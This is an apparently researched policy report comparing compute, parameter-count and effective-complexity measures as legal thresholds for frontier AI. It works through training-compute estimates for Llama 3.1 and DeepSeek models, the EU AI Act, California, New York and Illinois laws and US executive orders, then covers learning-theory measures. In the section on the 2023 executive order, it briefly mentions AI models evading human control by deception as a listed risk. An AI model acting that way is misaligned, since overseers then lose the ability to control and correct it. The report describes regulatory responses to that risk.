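# Parameter count, training compute and effective complexity as thresholds in AI regulation

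## What a regulatory threshold does and what it can count

An AI model is a large collection of numbers that a computer adjusts, through a long calculation called training, until the model becomes good at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Most released models are harmless. A few of the most capable could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and the European Union and some US states now place extra duties on the companies that build them, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. To identify these models, laws usually use a threshold, which is a value of some measured quantity above which the duties apply. The quantity is usually the amount of computation used in training, and the best-known thresholds are 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California.

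With a numerical threshold, developers can tell in advance whether a law applies to them, and the regulator can find out without examining every model. Neither would be possible if a legislature wrote "dangerous models" into the law and left the rest to judgement. LawAI, a legal research group, argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a draft state policy report, that thresholds help to keep regulation proportionate and narrow, but warned that fixed numbers are particularly likely to go out of date.

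*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) links training computation to risk in three steps. More computation tends to lower a model's loss, which is its average error at prediction, lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Each link has exceptions, so computation is at best a crude proxy for risk. The paper concludes that a threshold should serve as an easily applied first filter to select models for closer examination, which should then determine the safeguards each model needs. Other regulators already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in detail only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess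 the risks they create.

If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody may look at that model at all. This difference is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the duties it automatically triggers fairly light. California's law partly follows this approach. Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, according to the National Law Review, but the most demanding duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

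### The quantities and the formula C = 6ND

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, typically words or pieces of words, and the number of training tokens measures how much text the model processed during training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model. It grows with every answer, and a threshold on training compute excludes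 it.

Parameters, tokens and training compute are tied together by a simple approximation, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Take a single token in training. On its way through the network, each parameter multiplies one number and the computer adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N for a model with N parameters. The computer then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the layers to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, gives the reason: at every layer the computer must work out how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the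 layer's inputs, and each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass did. So the backward pass adds 4N, each token costs 6N, and a run over D tokens costs

C ≈ 6ND

The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. This computation depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. In Kaplan and colleagues' equations for a transformer of standard shape, the omitted part is L/12w times the main term of the forward pass, where L is the length of the text in tokens and w is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it). They trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, so the omitted part is small for any model with a width much greater than 85. Developers now train on far longer passages. At 64,000 tokens and a width of about 7,000, including the omitted part would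 add roughly three quarters to the count, unless the developer uses sparse attention, which skips most of the comparisons, as several now do.

A second complication is which parameters to count in N. A dense model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The developer must store all the parameters, but the amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, those that process a given token, so only these belong in the formula. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention when it estimates the compute behind other developers' models.

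### Two open models of 2024

Two models from 2024 show how much the measures can diverge. Both are old by the standards of late 2026, but their developers published the inputs to these measures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most of its layers contain 256 routed experts, eight of which process any given token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

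| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters (N) | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operations per token (6N) | 2,430 billion | 222 billion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V3 has about 1.7 times as many total parameters as Llama, but its training took less than a tenth of the computation. A threshold of 500 billion parameters would cover DeepSeek-V3 and exempt Llama, while a threshold of 10^25 operations does the reverse.

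The compute figures are close to other estimates. Meta's own figure for Llama is 3.8 × 10^25. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at the company, gives about 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3, about 13% above the 222 billion in the table. The attention term that *CWM* sets out would account for most of the difference. The engineers' figure implies a total of 3.7 × 10^24, while *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) arrives at 2.9 × 10^24 from a separate cost model. By any of these estimates, DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of Llama's compute. Using the total parameter count in the formula instead of the active count causes a much larger error. DeepSeek-V3 then appears to have used 6 × 10^25 operations, 18 times too many, which moves it from a third of the European threshold to six times the threshold.

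Neither ranking settles which model is more capable. DeepSeek tested the two base models (the versions before any fine-tuning) under the same conditions, and its own did better on most tests. It scored 64.4 against 52.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama led on a few tests of reading and factual recall. DeepSeek was testing its own product, but the margins are wide, and compute ranks this pair in the wrong order. Parameter count ranks it correctly but fails on another pair in the same comparison. Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model with less than a third of the parameters of the older DeepSeek-V2, beats it by 58.3 to 51.4 on MMLU-Pro. Designs and training data differ too much between developers for either number to rank individual models reliably. A filter only requires that most of the dangerous models lie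 above the line.

DeepSeek's more recent models reveal further limits of both counts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the European threshold, but a correction as large as the one for DeepSeek-V3 would put the model above it. 6ND is therefore accurate enough to separate models that differ by a factor of ten, but not to decide a case this close. The report also covers V4-Flash, a smaller model that took about a quarter as much computation to train by the same formula. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash matched V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it could use more tokens to think before answering, so extra inference compute made up for less training compute. V4-Flash still trailed V4-Pro on the hardest tasks that involve acting over many steps.

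The next model has no single active parameter count. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it uses 8 billion parameters per token while reading its input and 16 billion while writing. Its total is 552 billion, or 748 billion including a separate memory module that it uses sparingly. During training, the model makes a prediction at every token, so 16 billion is probably the right N, and with 45 trillion tokens the formula gives 4.3 × 10^24. That is less than half the figure for V4-Pro, though DeepSeek says the new model matches V4-Pro's base model in knowledge, reasoning and coding.

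### Effective complexity and effective compute

Effective complexity is an umbrella term for measures of how many of a model's parameters contribute something distinct to what it computes, which might be useful if the parameter count is a poor guide. If two units in a network always compute the same thing, the second adds parameters but doesn't expand what the network can express, so a good measure would count the pair roughly once. One family of measures, effective dimension, counts the directions in which a change to the parameters would noticeably alter the model's behaviour on given data. No known law uses any measure of effective complexity. Effective compute, despite its similar name, is a different idea that adjusts training compute for better methods. Heim and Koessler define it as the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the improvements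 in algorithms. Its value depends on which earlier model and which test of performance are used for comparison. For example, a model might have four times the effective compute of GPT-4 as judged by prediction error. Heim and Koessler think companies can use effective compute internally, but they advise regulators against using it for now.

### Five tests for a measure

Whatever a law counts, the same questions decide whether the count is any use as a trigger:

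- Does it track dangerous capability?
- Can a developer know the value before training starts?
- Can an outsider check it?
- What does it cost a developer to change the number without losing capability?
- How many developers does a given line catch?

Heim and Koessler rated eleven candidate measures on a similar list of features, but effective complexity was not among them. These are their ratings for four of the measures.

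| Measure | Correlation with risk | Known before training | Outsiders can verify | Difficulty of circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Low to medium | Yes | High | Medium |
| Training compute | Medium | Yes | High | High |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | No | Medium | Medium |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | No | Medium | Low to medium |

Heim and Koessler call the ratings a first pass, but the pattern is plausible. The measures closest to risk are the ones that nobody can know until the model exists. Parameter count rates lower than compute mainly because developers can alter it so easily. Switching to a mixture-of-experts design can raise it without making the model more capable, and pruning, which removes parameters after training, can lower it without making the model much weaker. Compute's high rating rests on the narrower argument that, with a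 fixed design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler treat improvements in method as ordinary progress, not evasion. That fairly describes developers' motives, but the effect for the regulator is the same, because a model of a given ability falls below the threshold either way.

The number of developers a compute threshold covers depends largely on how much it costs to reach. In 2024, Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* estimated that training on Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $10 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26, assuming $2 per chip-hour and an extra 50% for failed runs and other mishaps. Clark predicted that the European Union would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected. DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for V3 implies about $17 million for 10^25 operations, which is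 the same order of magnitude as Clark's estimate. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies over time.

California has written some of these tests into law. Section 22757.14 of its Business and Professions Code requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with a first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether people can tell before training or deployment that a definition covers them, how complicated it is to tell, and whether outside parties can verify the answer. It must also consider comparable federal and international thresholds and comments from academics, industry, government and the open-source community.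 The list does not include how well a definition tracks dangerous capability or how easily a developer could avoid it. The closest provision is a general instruction that the definitions should reflect technological developments and the scientific literature, and that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier. The department cannot change the number itself. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators replaced that power with the department's yearly recommendations, according to a California Assembly analysis. Any change to the threshold therefore has to go through the Legislature.

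## What the laws count and why

Most American compute thresholds come from a single executive order, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California kept the order's figure of 10^26 operations, and New York and Illinois later adopted California's definition. The European Union chose 10^25, but its regulator can depart from that figure in individual cases. The table shows the law as of late 2026.

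| Text | What it counts | Main duties above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
| EU guidelines of July 2025 | 10^23 operations and type of output | Technical documentation, copyright policy | In use |
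| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Safety plan, means of shutdown, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; second tier at $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework in the second tier | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Safety framework, incident reports | Enacted, amended March 2026 |
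| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Safety framework, incident reports, outside evaluation | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | As in California | Transparency, assessment, security testing | Discussion draft |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber test | None; voluntary early access for the government | In force |

### The 2023 executive order

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used parameter count to describe the models of concern and compute to decide who had to report. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general model with "at least tens of billions of parameters" that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating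 cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to keep users from these abilities.

A company can't apply such a definition until it has built and tested the model. For reporting, the order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions. Until then, the requirements covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (another name for its parameters), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Owners of computing clusters had to report any with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so the government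 would have learned from these reports who could train a model above the main threshold.

The parameter and compute measures could give different answers for the same model. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a biological model with 5 billion parameters passes 10^23 operations after about 3.3 trillion tokens, though it has far fewer than "tens of billions" of parameters. The interim rule covered "any model" above the compute threshold, but the information to report concerned dual-use foundation models. It was therefore unclear whether the developer of this model had to report.

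The order gave no reasons for its figures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, groups 10^26 with proposals to set the threshold above every model already in use. The figure was about five times the compute behind OpenAI's GPT-4, and according to the article, no known model had passed it. A threshold that high would apply only to a later generation of models.

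The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. The article's example is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers modified to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly. In some fields, according to the article, a dangerous model may need so little compute that no compute threshold would restrict anyone in practice.

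The Department of Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act places some duties on every general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and heavier duties on models "with systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text as of 27 July 2026, puts a model in the heavier category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it,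 assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack.

Crossing 10^25 therefore shifts the burden of proof to the provider. The provider may contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, according to a law firm's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). According to a think-tank commentary, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), the provider must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. If so, a rebuttal should get easier as newer models overtake it. In California the threshold is itself the definition, so a developer above it can't contest the classification by arguing that its model is harmless, and the law doesn't apply to a dangerous model that falls below it.

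*Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU law, gives the drafters' reasoning. It calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and notes that people may only discover the full range of a model's abilities after its release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which were then estimated to cost tens of millions of euros to train. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* lists GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra among the models the threshold covered. The EU meant to include the leading models of the day, while the American order was meant to start just beyond them, which probably explains the tenfold gap better than any disagreement about where danger begins. The Center for Data Innovation complains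 that none of these definitions has a strong technical basis. The stated reasons largely support this criticism, since they relate the numbers to the models that existed at the time and cite no evidence that a particular dangerous ability appears at 10^25 or 10^26.

Recital 111 also specifies much of what counts toward total training compute: pre-training (the first large training run), fine-tuning, the generation of synthetic data, and anything else intended to improve the model before deployment. This could decide a close case such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is just below the threshold on its pre-training tokens alone and would exceed it with even a modest amount of later training.

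The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure adopted under powers the law already gives it. Under Article 51, it must do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make the number out of date. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object, or six if either extends the period. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed several other duties but left the 10^25 threshold and the Commission's power to change it in place. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. California's technology department, by comparison, can only recommend changes.

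### Where European law still counts parameters

Parameter count comes first in Annex XIII, the list of seven criteria that the Commission must consider before it designates a model. The copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, lists the size or quality of the training data second, compute third, and the kinds of input and output the model handles fourth. The annex gives no figure for parameter count and does not weight any of the seven criteria. A draft from February 2024, *Annex IXc*, also listed parameters first. Recital 111 gives data, users, autonomy and access to tools as examples of the same criteria, but omits parameters.

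The annex also does not specify whether to count total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has eighteen times as many total parameters as active ones. The model is below the compute threshold, so the presumption does not apply to it, but the Commission would have to decide which count to use if it considered designating the model.

Under *Annex XII*, the Act also requires providers to tell the companies that build on their models "the architecture and number of parameters".

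The Act's only parameter figure is in recital 98 and concerns which models are general-purpose. As the European Commission quotes the recital, generality could "also be determined by a number of parameters". Under the recital, models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels). A billion parameters was a low threshold even in 2024, and the recital gives no figure for the amount of data.

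The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, replaced this with a compute figure. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines illustrate the threshold with eight small models, some on each side of it. These have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and their training took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

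Compute is a natural replacement for the recital's two conditions because it is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data. It is also a stricter test for the smallest models the recital covers. A model with exactly one billion parameters needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines to mean that a smaller or more efficient variant counts as a general-purpose model whenever the larger model it came from met the test. The duties at this level, technical documentation and a copyright policy, are fairly light.

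### The one-third rule

Many companies take a model that someone else has trained and train it further. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of this is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. According to a briefing by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), the new provider's duties cover only the modification, and the rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later versions belong to the same model's life cycle.

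A third of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, and that model has systemic risk, the modifier uses a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama, this substitute is much lower than the true third, so a modifier has a reason to find out the real number.

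The rule's weakness is that it measures the compute used for a modification, while the guidelines are concerned with how much the modification changes the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that many methods applied after pre-training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, at a small fraction of the cost. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable while using far less than a third of the original training compute. The criterion is only indicative, though, so the Commission could still argue that a modification below the threshold had changed the model significantly.

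### California's two bills

California's legislature first tried to regulate these models with SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of at least $10 million. Beyond disclosure, the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were.

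Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he objected to its threshold. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the veto message at length.

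A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and does not cover the smaller models he had worried about. An earlier version of the bill covered some models below the threshold, but legislators removed them to meet opponents' concerns and raised the revenue tier from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Legislature explained the choice in the findings of the final text, reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that those companies' models may also pose catastrophic risk in future and that this might need another law.

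SB 53 applies as soon as a developer begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue need only state the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company in its transparency report, and does not have to discuss danger. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

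Companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above the threshold must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These companies must also summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report. For models they use internally, they send summaries to the state, normally every three months.

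California's total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and developers now use a lot of compute for it, so a count that left it out would increasingly understate the compute used in training. California does not list synthetic data generation, which the European recital includes. A developer near a threshold could therefore get different totals for the same model in the two places, which also set different thresholds.

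SB 53 is less clear about what happens when one company fine-tunes another's frontier model. Its definition of the model counts the compute from both the original training and the fine-tuning, but it defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model has no obligations under SB 53 unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The EU's one-third rule applies to modifiers who use much less compute.

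### New York, Illinois and the cheaper models

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, originally had two provisions that California's law lacks. To be covered, a model had to cost at least $100 million in compute as well as exceed 10^26 operations. The act also covered cheaper models made by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the compute for distillation cost at least $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

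The act's $100 million cost floor would have mattered more each year. Clark estimated that a run of 10^26 operations cost about that much in 2024, so at first the two conditions would have covered nearly the same models. As chips improved and computation got cheaper, the same run would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the act, so the floor would in effect have raised the compute threshold automatically.

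CSIS thinks legislators probably added the distillation clause because of R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that appeared very capable and very cheap. The $5 million figure fits this explanation, since it is just below the cost DeepSeek reported for V3, the model it built R1 on. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, but DeepSeek made it mainly by applying reinforcement learning to V3, so the clause probably would not have covered it. CSIS also notes that a clause tied to one technique misses small, powerful models made in other ways. It supposes that New York's legislators dropped the clause for that reason, but they may equally have wanted to match California. A model distilled from a frontier model now falls under the New York law only if it meets the ordinary threshold.

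Illinois SB 315 uses California's definition but goes further by requiring developers to have outside evaluators examine their models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists it with the California and New York laws as enacted. Massachusetts S. 2630 would follow the same definition. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would instead cover developers that have spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on models over the previous twelve months. CSIS reads the second condition as an attempt to include the many experiments that precede a cheap final run. The Massachusetts and Michigan bills were at an early stage when CSIS completed its comparison in June 2026.

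### Federal and other national texts

No federal statute in force sets a compute threshold. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would adopt California's definition nationally, but the Congressional Research Service still described it as a discussion draft in July 2026.

The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed by President Trump on 2 June, creates a category of "covered frontier model" without setting a threshold for compute or parameters. Agencies are to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what level of ability puts a model in the category. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a licensing requirement.

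This measures one dangerous capability directly, which no compute threshold does. But a developer can't calculate the result before training, and outsiders can't check a classified score. The Congressional Research Service also points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Outside the United States and the EU, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, bases risk-management duties on cumulative training compute. The statute leaves the threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. None of these texts uses effective dimension or any other measure of effective complexity.

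### Why parameter count became secondary

In 2023 the American order made parameter count part of its main definition. The EU's Act later listed it among several criteria and mentioned it in a recital, and a year after the Act became law, the Commission's guidelines turned that mention into a compute figure. SB 53 uses the word "parameter" only to explain what a model weight is. Recital 111 defends compute without comparing it to parameter count, and neither the recital nor the American order explains why compute is preferred.

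*The Role of Compute Thresholds* comes closest to explaining the choice of compute. It notes that a regulator can quantify compute objectively, a developer can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Parameter count has these advantages too, and is easier to establish. The article's other points favour compute over parameter count. Compute tracks performance more closely because it reflects the amount of training data as well as the size of the model. It is also expensive, so a high compute threshold almost automatically spares universities and small companies. A parameter threshold is much less effective at sparing them, since a mixture-of-experts design makes extra parameters cheap.

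## Learning theory: what effective-complexity measures capture

Learning theorists gave up on parameter count because it is a poor guide to how well a model will do on new data. They developed most measures of effective complexity to find a better guide, and several work well for that purpose. A regulator would need to use them to judge what a model can do, which is a much larger inference.

### Why counting parameters fails

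A model needs enough parameters to express the pattern in its data, but in classical statistics extra parameters are a risk, because a model with too many also fits noise in its training examples and does worse on new ones. Capacity bounds give an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. With D parameters and m training examples, a typical bound is about √(D/m).

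This bound is often useless for modern networks. RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, has about 335 million parameters, and a common test is to fine-tune it on roughly 3,700 sentence pairs to recognise paraphrases. The formula then allows a gap of about 300, although an error rate can't exceed 1. In practice the fine-tuning works well.

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, describes a pattern called "double descent". As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts. Once the model is large enough to fit every training example exactly, further growth makes the error fall again. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) reproduced the curve by training wider and wider versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on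 small photographs in 100 categories.

Researchers disagree about how general the curve is. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that it appears in many types of model, but also cites researchers who doubted in 2023 that it is inherent to deep learning. In the experiments by Maddox and colleagues, the average loss showed the hump on clean data, but the error rate showed it only after they mislabeled 20% of the training images. The case against parameter counting holds even without the hump, because networks with far more parameters than training examples often do well on new data.

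If a linear model has k parameters and n data points, with n smaller than k, its parameters can change in at least k − n independent directions without changing any prediction on the training data. The data can therefore determine at most n of the parameters. Pre-training a language model is a less extreme case, since Llama 3.1 405B had about 39 training tokens per parameter. But even unlimited data can't determine the individual values of parameters that the model's design makes redundant.

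The model y = abx multiplies its input x by two parameters, a and b, and only their product affects the output. Setting a = 1 and b = 6 gives the same function as a = 2 and b = 3. The parameter count is 2, but the model can express only the functions that y = cx can, so a good measure of complexity should treat a and b as one parameter.

### Effective dimensionality from curvature

Imagine the loss as a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each parameter and the height showing how badly the model predicts. Training ends near the bottom of a valley. Where the valley wall is steep, even a small change to the parameters spoils the predictions, so the data have determined that direction. Along a flat direction the parameters could have taken many other values. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the loss, captures this shape, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on give the curvature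 along independent directions. In 1992 the physicist David MacKay used them to count the determined directions:

N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

The constant z sets how much curvature a direction needs to count. A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its curvature is far above z, and nearly 0 if it is far below. Suppose a three-parameter model has curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01. With z = 1, the three terms are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, so the effective dimensionality is about 1.5 out of 3. In the model y = abx, the loss stays constant when a and b change but their product doesn't. One of the two curvatures at a perfect fit is therefore zero, and N_eff can't exceed 1.

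Maddox and colleagues tested whether moving a network's parameters along flat directions changes its predictions. They trained a network with 2,181 parameters to separate points on a spiral, then moved the parameters along the 500 flattest directions by about half the length of the parameter vector. The network still classified every point the same way. A shift about a hundred times smaller along the three steepest directions visibly changed the boundary between the classes.

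The paper's main result is that effective dimensionality, computed from training data alone, correlates with loss on new images. The correlation was 0.94 across ResNet-18 models of different widths and 0.93 across networks that varied in both width and depth. In both cases, models with higher effective dimensionality did worse. The logarithm of a simpler measure based on the size of the weights did about as well (0.94 and 0.98). These correlations also come only from models with a training loss below 0.1. Language models don't reach such a low loss in pre-training, because nobody can predict the next word of ordinary text with near certainty, so the result may not carry over to them.

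The count also depends heavily on z. In the example, the three curvatures give an effective dimensionality of about 0.5 with z = 100 and about 2.5 with z = 0.01. The choice of z would matter little if networks had a few large curvatures and many near zero, because any z in the gap between them would give about the same count. Maddox and colleagues describe such a gap as typical, but Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found none in Pythia-1B, an open language model. When they made the count a hundred times more sensitive to weak curvature, it grew about fifteenfold and showed no sign of levelling off. The number of parameters that matter in a language model may therefore have no natural value independent of the choice of z.

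### Effective dimension from Fisher information

A related measure replaces the Hessian with Fisher information, which describes how much a model's output probabilities shift when its parameters change. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021), by Amira Abbas and colleagues, starts from the question of how many parameters are truly active in a model. Their global version averages over the whole parameter space instead of describing one trained model:

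d_eff = 2 log [ (1/V) ∫ √det(I + κF(θ)) dθ ] / log κ, where κ = γn / (2π log n)

Here V is the volume of the parameter space, F(θ) is the Fisher matrix at the parameters θ, rescaled to a standard average size, n is the number of data points and γ is a constant. If the Fisher matrix is the same everywhere, with eigenvalues fᵢ, the formula reduces to a sum of log(1 + κfᵢ) / log κ over the directions. More data makes κ larger, so directions with smaller eigenvalues begin to add noticeably to the sum.

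*A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (2020) explains effective dimension geometrically, by counting the cubes of side 1/√n needed to cover the space of models, where n is the number of data points. With more data the cubes shrink, and directions that were too thin to add to the count start to span several cubes. For example, if a model's Fisher eigenvalues are in the ratio 100 to 1 to 0.01 and γ = 1, the same model has an effective dimension of about 1.5 for a thousand data points, 1.9 for a million and 2.3 for a billion.

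*The power of quantum neural networks* (2020) proves that the effective dimension approaches the highest rank of the Fisher matrix as n grows without limit. For the model y = abx that limit is 1, as it should be. But once n is large enough, the effective dimension of a large model whose Fisher matrix has full rank is of the same order as the parameter count it was meant to replace. The determinant in the formula also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which makes direct calculation difficult for large models.

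*The power of quantum neural networks* also reports an experiment in which a network's effective dimension rose as the researchers randomised more of its training data. A measure of complexity should behave this way, because random data contain no simple rule and the network has to memorise them. The result matters for regulation because memorising noise does not give a model any useful or dangerous ability.

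### Intrinsic dimension and its reversal

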